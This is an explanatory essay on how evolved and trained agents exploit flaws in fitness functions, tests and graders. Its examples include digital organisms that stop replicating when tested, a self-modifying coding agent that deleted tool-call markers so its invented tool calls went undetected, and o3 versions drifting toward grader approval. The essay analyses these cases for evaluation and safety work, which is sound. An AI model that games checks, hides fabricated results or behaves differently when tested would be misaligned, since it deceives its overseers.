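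Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of these had no wiring path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The selection criterion did not exclude such effects, which human designers rule out so that they can treat the cells as logic gates.

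The circuit had therefore adapted to physical details of the chip it evolved on. It worked throughout the ten-degree range, around 31°C, that the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output started to flicker to the wrong level. Moving the circuit to another region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same type. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of other evolved circuits also changed with the temperature and the particular piece of silicon.

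So evolving on hardware removes the simulator's errors, but one chip on one desk is also a narrow artificial environment. In this case, the lost performance was easy to recover. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations, about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance there.

Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score it on all of them. This would take no longer, since the chips can run side by side. The plan follows the same logic as Jakobi's random corridors. Thompson wasn't certain it would succeed, because ten chips can't cover every combination of conditions.

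### Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

A designer who finds a difference between test and use may want to add another test and remove whatever fails it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried this with Avida's organisms.

Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can become robust to harmful mutations, but they can also get better at the tasks that earn them energy, which lets them replicate faster. To study robustness alone, Ofria wanted to prevent mutations from increasing the replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

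Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as expected, but then started to rise, which should have been impossible. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Because they appeared not to replicate at all in the test, the system let them through, and they replicated faster than before once back in the main population.

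Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task with a probability of one half had a 50 per cent chance of appearing slow during its test. If it survived, it could then use the task in the main environment. Exact copies of a survivor weren't tested, because the test took place only when a mutation occurred.

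The fix that worked was to drop the separate test. Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could satisfy this rule only by actually replicating no faster than its ancestors, as Ofria had intended.

Once a test determines which agents survive, it becomes part of the selection criterion, and agents can evolve to exploit its loopholes just as they can those in the fitness function. Randomising the inputs closed one loophole, but as long as the system measured replication in one environment and rewarded it in another, agents could still gain by behaving differently in the two.

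The same thing can happen more slowly with tests that an engineer runs by hand. Suppose the engineer evolves a warehouse robot, tries the winner in a real aisle, and scraps it and starts again if it fails. If every run produces a bad robot and a bad robot has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass within 20 runs. This is much weaker selection than evolution applies, but it is enough to make a single pass unconvincing. A robot that passes after many failed attempts should face a new trial that was not used to choose it.

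### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

No single check covers every possible failure, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest resources and use real equipment only for robots that have passed them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch the top performers | Behaviour that plainly isn't the intended job | Behaviour that looks right; rare failures |
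| Score them on a second measure that selection never uses | A rising score with no improvement at the job | Faults that raise both measures |
| Change the environment | Reliance on one layout, opponent, chip or temperature | Faults that every version shares |
| Consult a domain expert | Broken requirements that nobody wrote down | Whatever the expert isn't shown |
| Run a limited trial in real use | Effects that the simulation left out | Rare or slow failures |

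Watching evolved agents act takes minutes and reveals many exploits that their scores alone would not show. Lehman and colleagues report that the developers of the video game NERO placed walls around evolving robots to make them learn to walk around obstacles. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. In a 1997 university competition, students entered programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved entry would have looked excellent in a table of results, but it won many matches by requesting a move so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed when they enlarged their boards to include it.

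A second measure would also have exposed that player and Krcah's tenfold jump in score. For the player, the organisers could have counted the games it won by getting five in a row. For the warehouse robot, the engineer could count the undamaged boxes on the destination shelf at the end of the day. The two measures should rely on different equipment where possible, because a faulty simulator can corrupt both. When Feldt's simulator registered no force on the aircraft, any second score computed from that force would have been just as wrong. If the engineer starts discarding robots because of the second measure, it becomes part of the criterion and the engineer needs a third.

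The third check should include changes of different sizes. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Pinville, Koos and colleagues) distinguishes robustness, or performing well in conditions close to those used for evaluation, from generalisation to substantially different conditions. Good results in a few environments guarantee neither. Moving the shelves by 20 centimetres tests robustness, while switching to a different warehouse tests generalisation. Running the robot in a physics simulator written by other people is also useful because the two simulators are unlikely to have the same bug, though they may make the same simplification.

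Expert review comes fourth because an expert's time is expensive and the first three checks remove the obvious failures. Experts can recognise an absurd lens or layout of rock layers when its designers can't, but they can also be wrong about designs that merely look strange. Midway through Thompson's experiment, the circuits' output would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer", yet a circuit that worked evolved from them. So it is better to ask an expert which requirement a design breaks than whether it looks acceptable. If the expert can't name one, the engineer has reason to test the design further, but not yet to reject it.

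A trial in real use is the only check that includes everything the simulation left out. It should be small and supervised, and it should limit what the agent can reach, since AI agents have acted on real systems during what their developers thought were isolated tests. Otherwise it should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, because a trial held on a cleared floor on a Sunday would repeat Ofria's mistake of measuring behaviour in a separate environment.

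The size of a trial limits what it can establish. If a robot completes *n* independent deliveries without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 perfect deliveries, the robot might still drop one box in 100, or ten a day in a warehouse that handles 1,000 boxes daily. Short trials also can't detect failures that take time to develop. Parts wear, and some electronic circuits work normally for a long time before their behaviour changes abruptly.

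### Warning signs

Some results should make an engineer suspicious even before the checks begin:

- Near-perfect scores early in a run on a problem that should be hard.
- A sudden jump in the best score, or many candidates that reach the same perfect score at once.
- An improvement that should be impossible, such as the rising replication rates in Ofria's experiment.
- Winners at the edge of what the rules allow, such as the smallest permitted body or the tallest.
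- Controllers that ignore most of their sensors on a task that seems to need them.
- A component that affects performance although it has no known connection to the output.
- A large difference between the score used for selection and any other measure of the same job.

Each of these signs is a good reason to stop the run and look at the winners, which usually takes less time than letting a faulty run finish. But none of them proves that something is wrong. For example, an Avida organism's energy supply jumps when it first performs the hardest logic operation, and the organism really has acquired that ability.

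Warning signs in a population's scores are stronger evidence of a loophole than their absence is of real progress. *Evolving oscillators in silico* describes circuits that came very close to their target frequencies, but only by aliasing a harmonic, so that a multiple of the target frequency passed for the target itself. A population that enters a loophole by small steps produces a smooth curve of rising scores, just as one making real progress does.

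### Results that should stop a release

The engineer should decide before the trial which results would rule out using the robot, because it is easy to excuse a bad result after months of work.

Evidence that the agent behaves differently when it is being tested should stop a release, whatever the scores are. All the other checks assume that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use, so their good results mean little if that assumption fails. A single serious injury or near miss should also stop the release, because a trial of a few hundred deliveries can't show that such events are rare enough to accept.

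A large gap between simulated and real performance is also a reason to stop, even if the real performance seems adequate. Suppose the robot delivers 99 per cent of boxes in simulation and 93 per cent in the trial, and the company needs only 90. The trial covered only a few of the conditions the robot will meet, and the engineer was relying on the simulation for the rest. Until somebody can explain the 6-point gap, the simulation is poor evidence about the others.

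For ordinary failures, the engineer can set a limit in advance and choose the size of the trial to match. If the company can tolerate one dropped box in 1,000, the robot has to complete about 3,000 deliveries without dropping any. If it drops one, it needs about 4,700. The engineer should also sort the failures by circumstance. The robot that looked for the triangle succeeded in 97.5 per cent of its trials overall, but three of its five failures happened in the 25 trials where the triangle was on the left and the robot started from the position furthest away, a failure rate of 12 per cent. Jakobi thought it would almost certainly have reached the triangle given more time, so the pattern was harmless there. In a warehouse, the same pattern could mean that the robot fails to deliver one box in eight at one loading bay, while the average for the whole building still looks excellent.

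## Why an agent's own goals can differ from the criterion that selected it

Suppose that in every simulated warehouse the delivery shelf stands under the brightest lamp. One robot evolves to carry boxes to the shelf, and another evolves to carry them to the brightest light. Both make the same deliveries, so they get the same score and leave the same number of offspring. The company using the robots notices the difference only when it hangs a brighter lamp over the car park and the light-seeking robots carry their boxes outside.

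The fitness function has no loophole here, since it counts real deliveries and the simulator is accurate. But selection acts on what agents do in their trials, so it can't separate two aims that lead to the same behaviour there. If the aims lead to different behaviour in only a few trials, selection separates them slowly. If the lamp hangs somewhere else in 1 trial in 100, and the light-seeking robots fail that trial, shelf-seeking robots leave about 1 per cent more offspring. If they start as 1 robot in 1,000, they need almost 700 generations to become the majority. If the lamp moves in a quarter of the trials, they need about 24 generations.

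An agent can meet its selection criterion perfectly without having that criterion as its goal. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) evolved small simulated agents to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced agents with perfect scores. In seven of the 13, signals ran straight through the network from sensors to motors, while the other six had feedback connections. Some of the perfect agents had only two elements between their sensors and motors, which leaves little room for anything like a representation of the task. We can predict such an agent's behaviour exactly by saying that it tries to catch narrow blocks, but this describes the experimenter's rule and need not match anything inside the agent.

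For agents this simple, a goal can only mean an outcome they keep producing when circumstances change. Agents that learn during their lives need an internal signal that marks outcomes as good or bad. This signal is more definite, and researchers can compare it with the selection criterion.

### Agents that inherited a way of judging their situation

The computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman built a world of such agents in 1991, without computing a score for any of them. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes it as a grid with food, predators and hiding places, where an agent dies if its energy runs too low or a predator catches it, and reproduces once it has stored enough energy.

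Each agent inherits two neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's current situation is, and it never changes during the agent's life. The action network determines where the agent moves. Its starting weights are also inherited, but they change through reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent compares its current score with the previous one. If the score has risen, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, and if the score has fallen, it becomes less likely to. Offspring get mutated copies of the weights their parents were born with, so nothing a parent learned passes on directly.

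Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before going extinct. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone did far worse. They suggested that learning alone did well because random starting populations often contained a good evaluation network, which was enough for learning to produce good actions. Mitchell's summary of the idea in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* is that useful goals are easier to specify than useful ways of achieving them.

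The original study had no statistical tests and left out many settings, including the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping each after 2,000 steps.

| What could change the agents' behaviour | Average survival of the population (steps) |
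| --- | --- |
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random network) | 905 |
| Neither (random walk) | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The first two rows and the last are in the same order as in the original. Evolution alone did worse than random wandering, which is odd and may mean that 2,000 steps are too few for evolution to achieve much. The trials were certainly too short to check Ackley and Littman's most interesting finding, about what happened to the inherited judgements in the long run.

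To study this, Ackley and Littman let one long-lived population continue and tracked how fast different genes changed. Mutation affects all genes equally, but a gene that matters for survival changes slowly because many agents with mutations in it die. They compared genes for judging food, genes for acting towards food, and genes that did nothing. The genes that did nothing changed fastest, as expected. During the first 600,000 steps, the genes for judging food changed least. After that, the genes for acting towards food changed least, and the judgements became more variable.

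Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a form of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first had to learn becomes inborn. Early agents had to learn to approach food, and they could do so only if they were born judging nearby food to be good. Later agents approached food from birth, so a mutation that spoiled the judgement did less harm. Ackley and Littman called a related effect "shielding", in which a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection.

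An agent can therefore behave well even when the judgements it inherits have decayed. If its surroundings changed so that its instincts no longer worked, it would have to learn again, guided by an evaluation network that selection no longer preserved. The evidence comes from only one population, though. Rates of change also show how strongly selection preserved a gene, not what the agents came to judge as good. Mitchell and Forrest add that nobody had determined how strong the effect was.

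Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that individual learning worked against evolution in another simulated population until they gave the agents a built-in reward for mating. The reward was presumably needed because mating spreads an agent's genes but may bring the agent nothing that its learning rewards. With this reward, learning kept the population alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction. Learning also hid badly adapted agents from selection, much like shielding.

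### When the best reward is not fitness itself

So far the gap between judgement and criterion looks like a defect that selection failed to remove. It can also be useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced a framework that keeps two measures apart. Fitness is what the designer, or evolution, uses to assess an agent's whole life. Reward is the signal the agent learns from while it is alive. The designer looks for the reward that leads to the highest fitness:

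best reward = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is everything that happens over the lifetime of an agent that learns from reward *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over all the environments the agent might be born into. The candidate rewards include fitness itself, so the best reward does at least as well on average as rewarding the agent directly for fitness, and may do better.

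Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with an agent in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold boxes, whose positions stay the same throughout an agent's life but differ between agents. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it in that step. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

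In one version of the experiment, the agent lives for 20,000 steps but the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The table compares the one that led to the most eating with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

| Agent's state | Best reward | Best reward based on eating alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
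| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other state | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Opening an empty box doesn't change the reward based on eating, but it raises the hungry agent's reward by 0.04 for that step under the best reward. The agent with the best reward therefore spends the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them. By the time food appears, it has learned where the boxes are and how to move between them, and it eats from both. The agent with the eating-based reward mostly stays beside one box and waits for it to close, which takes ten steps on average, longer than the walk to the other box.

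The reward for eating still had to be much larger than the reward for opening a box. Agents that learned from some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often, but they didn't take the time to eat.

The best reward helps because the agent has a limited life and starts without knowing where the boxes are. An agent that already knew the best route would gain nothing from a liking for opening boxes. The result also depends on boxes working the same way in every possible environment. If food never arrived, the agent would presumably go on opening empty boxes, as it does for its first 10,000 steps. A designer can thus choose the reward that scores best on the fitness measure and still produce an agent that pursues something other than fitness, which will matter if the boxes stop being useful.

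Singh and colleagues found their rewards by a nearly exhaustive search, but evolution can produce similar distortions. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman's agents had an easy task because their evaluation networks received as inputs health and energy, the two quantities that determined death and reproduction. Batali and Grundy's own agents had to use less obvious inputs to work out which of 16 abstract states were good for them. In some simulations, the agents evolved fairly accurate judgements with systematic errors that often improved behaviour, for instance by making important features of the world easier to learn. In other simulations, learning gave no such benefit.

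### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the usual example of a gap between an agent's goals and its selection criterion. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving descendants. This gave humans desires for sex, food, status and the company of children, which for most of human history tended to produce descendants. Many people now use contraception to have sex without conceiving. They often understand evolution but don't regard it as a reason to have more children.

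*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this to trained AI. Training, like evolution, searches for a system that does well by some objective. Sometimes that system is itself a planner, called a mesa-optimizer, which compares possible actions by its own objective. Training affects the planner's objective only through the planner's performance, so any objective that leads to good performance during training can survive.

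They also argue that training may favour a substitute over the real objective if the substitute is simpler to represent or needs less calculation. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out how each meal affects their number, while a child who likes food can eat without that calculation. In the warehouse, heading for the light needs one sensor, while recognising the right shelf needs some kind of vision.

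As earlier sections showed, a fitness function may fail to capture the intended goal. The agent may also pursue something other than what the function measures, and repairing the function fixes only the first problem. The second is most dangerous in a capable planner, which can find new ways to pursue the wrong objective in situations it never met in training, whereas a simple robot that relies on the wrong cue is more likely to get stuck.

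The human case shows that strong selection can produce a capable planner with goals of its own, but a single example can't show how often this happens. *Evolution Solved Alignment* (Jacob Cannell, 2023) counts the human case as a success for evolution, because humans have become very numerous. That is a fair reply to the claim that an agent whose goals differ from the selection criterion must immediately fail by that criterion. However, substitute goals can serve the criterion well for a very long time and then stop doing so, and birth rates have now fallen below replacement level in many countries.

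### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that the comparison matches the wrong processes. In *Evolution Is a Bad Analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through a genome that sets up the brain's learning rules and reward signals. People then acquire their values by learning over a lifetime. Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly describe natural selection as optimising the initial state of a brain, which then continues to learn.

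AI developers usually adjust the network directly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small changes to all of a network's connections in whatever direction improves its results. Pope therefore compares it to learning within a lifetime. On that comparison, the relevant match is between people's values and the rewards they experienced growing up, which is much closer than the match between their values and their number of descendants.

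On Pope's view, people who use contraception are also comparable to an AI that developers retrained from scratch in a new environment, rather than to agents that selection shaped in one environment and that then failed in another. These people grew up in the modern world, and their brains learned from rewards they received there. Nora Belrose and Pope (2023) add in *AI Is Easy to Control* that developers can inspect and edit any part of a network, which evolution could not do with a brain.

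The two-level worlds of Ackley and Littman and of Singh and colleagues have the structure Pope describes, with an outer process that sets the rewards and an inner one that learns from them, so they model evolution better than they model most AI training. The objection that contraception is weak evidence about the size of the gap in trained AI seems right, because gradient descent controls a network in far more detail than natural selection controls a person's wants.

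But detailed control doesn't help if the training signal is the same for both aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from reinforcement learning. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The experiment involved no evolution, so it avoids the dispute about the analogy. It is also a very small case, and moving the coin easily fixes the fault. Observing good behaviour in training can't resolve the remaining disagreement about large models, which is over how many such coincidences their training contains and whether gradient descent tends to settle on the intended aim when several would earn the same reward.

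### Models that side with their grader

Developers now train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each answer or completed task. A model trained this way could aim to do what the user wants or to do whatever the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), an abstract of the study by Højmark and colleagues, points out that the two aims lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

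Højmark and colleagues separated the aim of satisfying graders from that of satisfying users or developers by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that aimed to raise its abilities and included no safety training. They trained each version further on invented documents, which taught it that graders reward one kind of behaviour while users or developers want another. They then counted how often each version behaved as each party preferred. Later versions chose the grader's preferred behaviour more often.

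This is better evidence than the coin example about the kind of system people use. All the versions came from the same run, so the trend suggests that something about the training pushed the model towards satisfying its grader. But this is one run of one model, and because that model had no safety training, the result doesn't establish how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. We also can't tell from the model's choices why it made them. It might want high marks for their own sake, or it might just have a strong habit of matching whatever it believes graders check.

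In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses such measurements to decide what to reward in training. That worry is worth taking seriously because Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently in a test that decided whether they survived. The method is safest when its results don't influence training.

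Humans were selected for reproduction but came to want other things, whereas the later versions of o3 moved towards what training rewarded and away from what the developers or users wanted. Early humans could hardly have aimed at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model can aim at its selection criterion directly, because it was trained on a great deal of text about graders, tests and rewards. This would do no harm if the criterion matched the intended goal perfectly, but an imperfect criterion gives such a model a reason to look for loopholes, for example in the tests that grade its code.

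### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues' result does not explain what pushed the model towards its grader. One hypothesis is that variety in training contributes, since more varied training with the same amount of computing may favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer has enough computing for 1,000 successful training episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that suits only that environment can be strengthened 1,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can be strengthened only ten times. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and then doing it, applies in all 100. Even if it succeeds only half as often as a good local habit, training strengthens it 500 times. With more computing, the local habits could also get enough practice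 to become reliable, so the hypothesis concerns only training with a fixed amount of computing.

Even if the hypothesis is right, varied training need not produce reward-seekers. Trying to do what the user wants also works across environments, so variety alone favors neither strategy. Which one a model learns would depend on how often the grader's judgement differs from the user's wishes, and on which strategy is easier to learn. Højmark and colleagues' result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because they compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on few or many environments with the same amount of compute, then measure whether each model follows the grader or the user when the two conflict.

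Such a strategy could also aim at something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking AI plausible should also consider similar motivations, some of which are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, one model might aim for a high mark on its current task, while another aims to be the version the developer keeps. The two could behave alike in ordinary training, but only the second would have a reason to accept a lower mark now to improve its chances of surviving a later round of selection.

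Varying the warehouse robot's training environments still removes accidental cues such as the lamp. It can't remove the link between reward and the grader's approval, because the grader's approval determines the reward in every environment. Aiming to do the task and aiming to get the grader's approval lead to different behaviour only in episodes where the grader is wrong, and in those episodes training rewards the model that follows the grader.

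## Selecting programs and AI agents with automated tests

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, so researchers now use language models trained on a lot of code in place of random mutation. These models can suggest changes that mostly run, and some of the changes contain a real idea. The rest of the evolutionary loop is mostly unchanged, with a program that scores every candidate and breeds from the high scorers. Better suggestions help evolution find good designs sooner, but can also help it find loopholes sooner, just as more search speeds up adaptation to a mistaken target in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. The results therefore depend heavily on how closely the evaluator fits its purpose.

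### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. One of the problems FunSearch works on concerns lists of *n* numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists have sums divisible by 3 in every position. With *n* = 2 there are nine lists, and a cap set can contain at most four of them. With *n* = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to *n* = 6.

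The researchers wrote most of the program by hand. It goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless that would complete a forbidden trio. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves, and at first it gives every list a priority of zero. FunSearch shows the language model two of the better functions so far, ordered by score, and the model writes the next one in the series.

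The evaluator runs the new function and returns the size of the resulting collection, or nothing if the collection isn't a cap set. This check is complete and takes little compute. Any two lists have exactly one possible third that would bring the sum to zero, so checking 512 lists means looking up the third list for each of 130,816 pairs. Using roughly a million suggestions from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for *n* = 8, larger than any known before. The score was the quantity the mathematicians wanted to increase, and the check ensured that the cap set was valid regardless of why the priority function worked.

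### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe FunSearch's successor, which can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of suggestions instead of millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that returns one or more scores. A cycle then has six steps:

1. A database supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration.
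2. The system puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. A language model writes an edit, which consists of the exact lines to replace and the new lines.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which produces a child.
5. The evaluator runs the child, starting with small, easy tests, and drops it early if it does badly.
6. The database stores the child with its scores.

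The database borrows from MAP-Elites, and also keeps separate subpopulations, so one successful approach doesn't immediately crowd out the others.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48, which works for complex numbers. The search works with decimals, but a method must be exact to be valid, so the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number.

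If the user wants speed, though, the number of multiplications is a proxy. Going from 49 to 48 cuts multiplications by 2 per cent, but a computer also spends time on additions and on moving numbers, which this score leaves out.

For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a search program instead of the mathematical object itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The user keeps only the object, so it doesn't matter if the program is unreadable or useless for anything else. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent and beat it in about 20 per cent.

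In engineering, a large gain on the score can mean a much smaller gain on the final goal. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one calculation in the training of Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. A scheduling rule the system evolved recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, a figure taken from the data centres where the rule had been running for over a year. When the system proposed a simpler chip circuit, Google required separate verification that the circuit still computed the same results.

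Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a neural network that plans the flow of power in electricity grids. After AlphaEvolve improved it, the network found feasible solutions to over 88 per cent of problems, up from 14 per cent. A feasible solution respects the grid's limits but is not necessarily the cheapest.

Accounts differ on how much work the user has to do. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues spent at most a few hours on average setting up each of 67 problems. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Users may be able to write a first evaluator quickly but need much longer to write one that evolution can't exploit.

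### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same loop to agents that write software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Proving this is impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

An agent here is a language model plus the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. Only the code evolves. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The offspring joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse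 than its parent.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems with automated tests. After 80 rounds on it, the best agent could replace single passages in a file, and could try a task several times and choose among the results. The table compares it with the first agent.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset), used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
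| SWE-bench Verified (subset), with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset), with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, a different set of programming tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |

This run never used Polyglot to select agents, so the doubled Polyglot score is good evidence that the agent had become better at programming in general. A separate run that selected agents on Polyglot raised their score on the full Polyglot set from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but its best agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

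Zhang and colleagues then used the same system to address a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without having run anything. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. The model also imitated these markers when it made up a tool call, so the evaluator detected made-up calls by searching the model's own text for the markers. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

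The descendant that got a perfect score by removing these markers did so after only two modifications in its lineage, although its instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the evaluator found no invented tool calls even if the model was still inventing them. Another descendant scored 1.67 without cheating, and its lineage had tried several real remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Selection on the score alone would favor the first descendant, even though it had not solved the problem.

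Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding it was not enough because the agents still controlled the log that the check relied on. A separate process that agents can't edit could record the tool calls instead. The researchers caught the cheat by reading the agent's changes, which they could do because the archive keeps every modification.

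### Proofs, spot checks and software tests

How much a pass is worth depends on the kind of evaluator.

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact check of a mathematical object | The object has the stated property | Whether that property is the one that matters |
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the right theorem |
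| Numerical check at sample points | The condition holds at those points | Everything between them |
| Software tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Other cases, and the quality of the code |
| Rubric written by a project's maintainer | The change meets the listed requirements | Unlisted requirements, and mistakes in applying the rubric |

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit numerical checks, a behavior they call a "cheating phenomenon". They mention evaluators that replaced a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, with a check at separate points. For example, if the evaluator checks only multiples of 0.001, cos(2000π*x*) passes with a value of 1 each time, although it drops to −1 halfway between them. One repair is to limit how steep the function may be. If its steepness never exceeds *L* and the checked points are a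 distance *d* apart, every point between them is within *d*/2 of a checked point, so the function can be at most *Ld*/2 lower there. Requiring a value above *Ld*/2 at every checked point therefore guarantees that the function is also positive between them.

A proof can also cover infinitely many cases that no evaluator could test one by one. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points that wraps around at the edges. The score was the average relative size over many large primes *p*, but the mathematicians wanted a construction that works for infinitely many. One that AlphaEvolve found has at most

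*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived formulas and proofs for such constructions, and in one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

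Machine-checked proofs now extend to some of the most famous problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that about 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours, and that writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Because the external force is part of the theorem, someone who wants to know what happens to a fluid without one needs a different theorem. Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one a reader needs.

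A correct proof about software can also be worthless if the statement it proves doesn't express the goal, and a person has to read the statement to decide whether it does. GenProg evolved a sorting program that always returns an empty list, and it is easy to prove that this program's output is always in order. The evaluator must also reject proofs that skip a step with a placeholder or assume extra axioms, and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

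Software tests leave more room for error, because they can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects, and a code change counts as a solution if it passes all the tests for its problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the faulty problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never named, so a correct program that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

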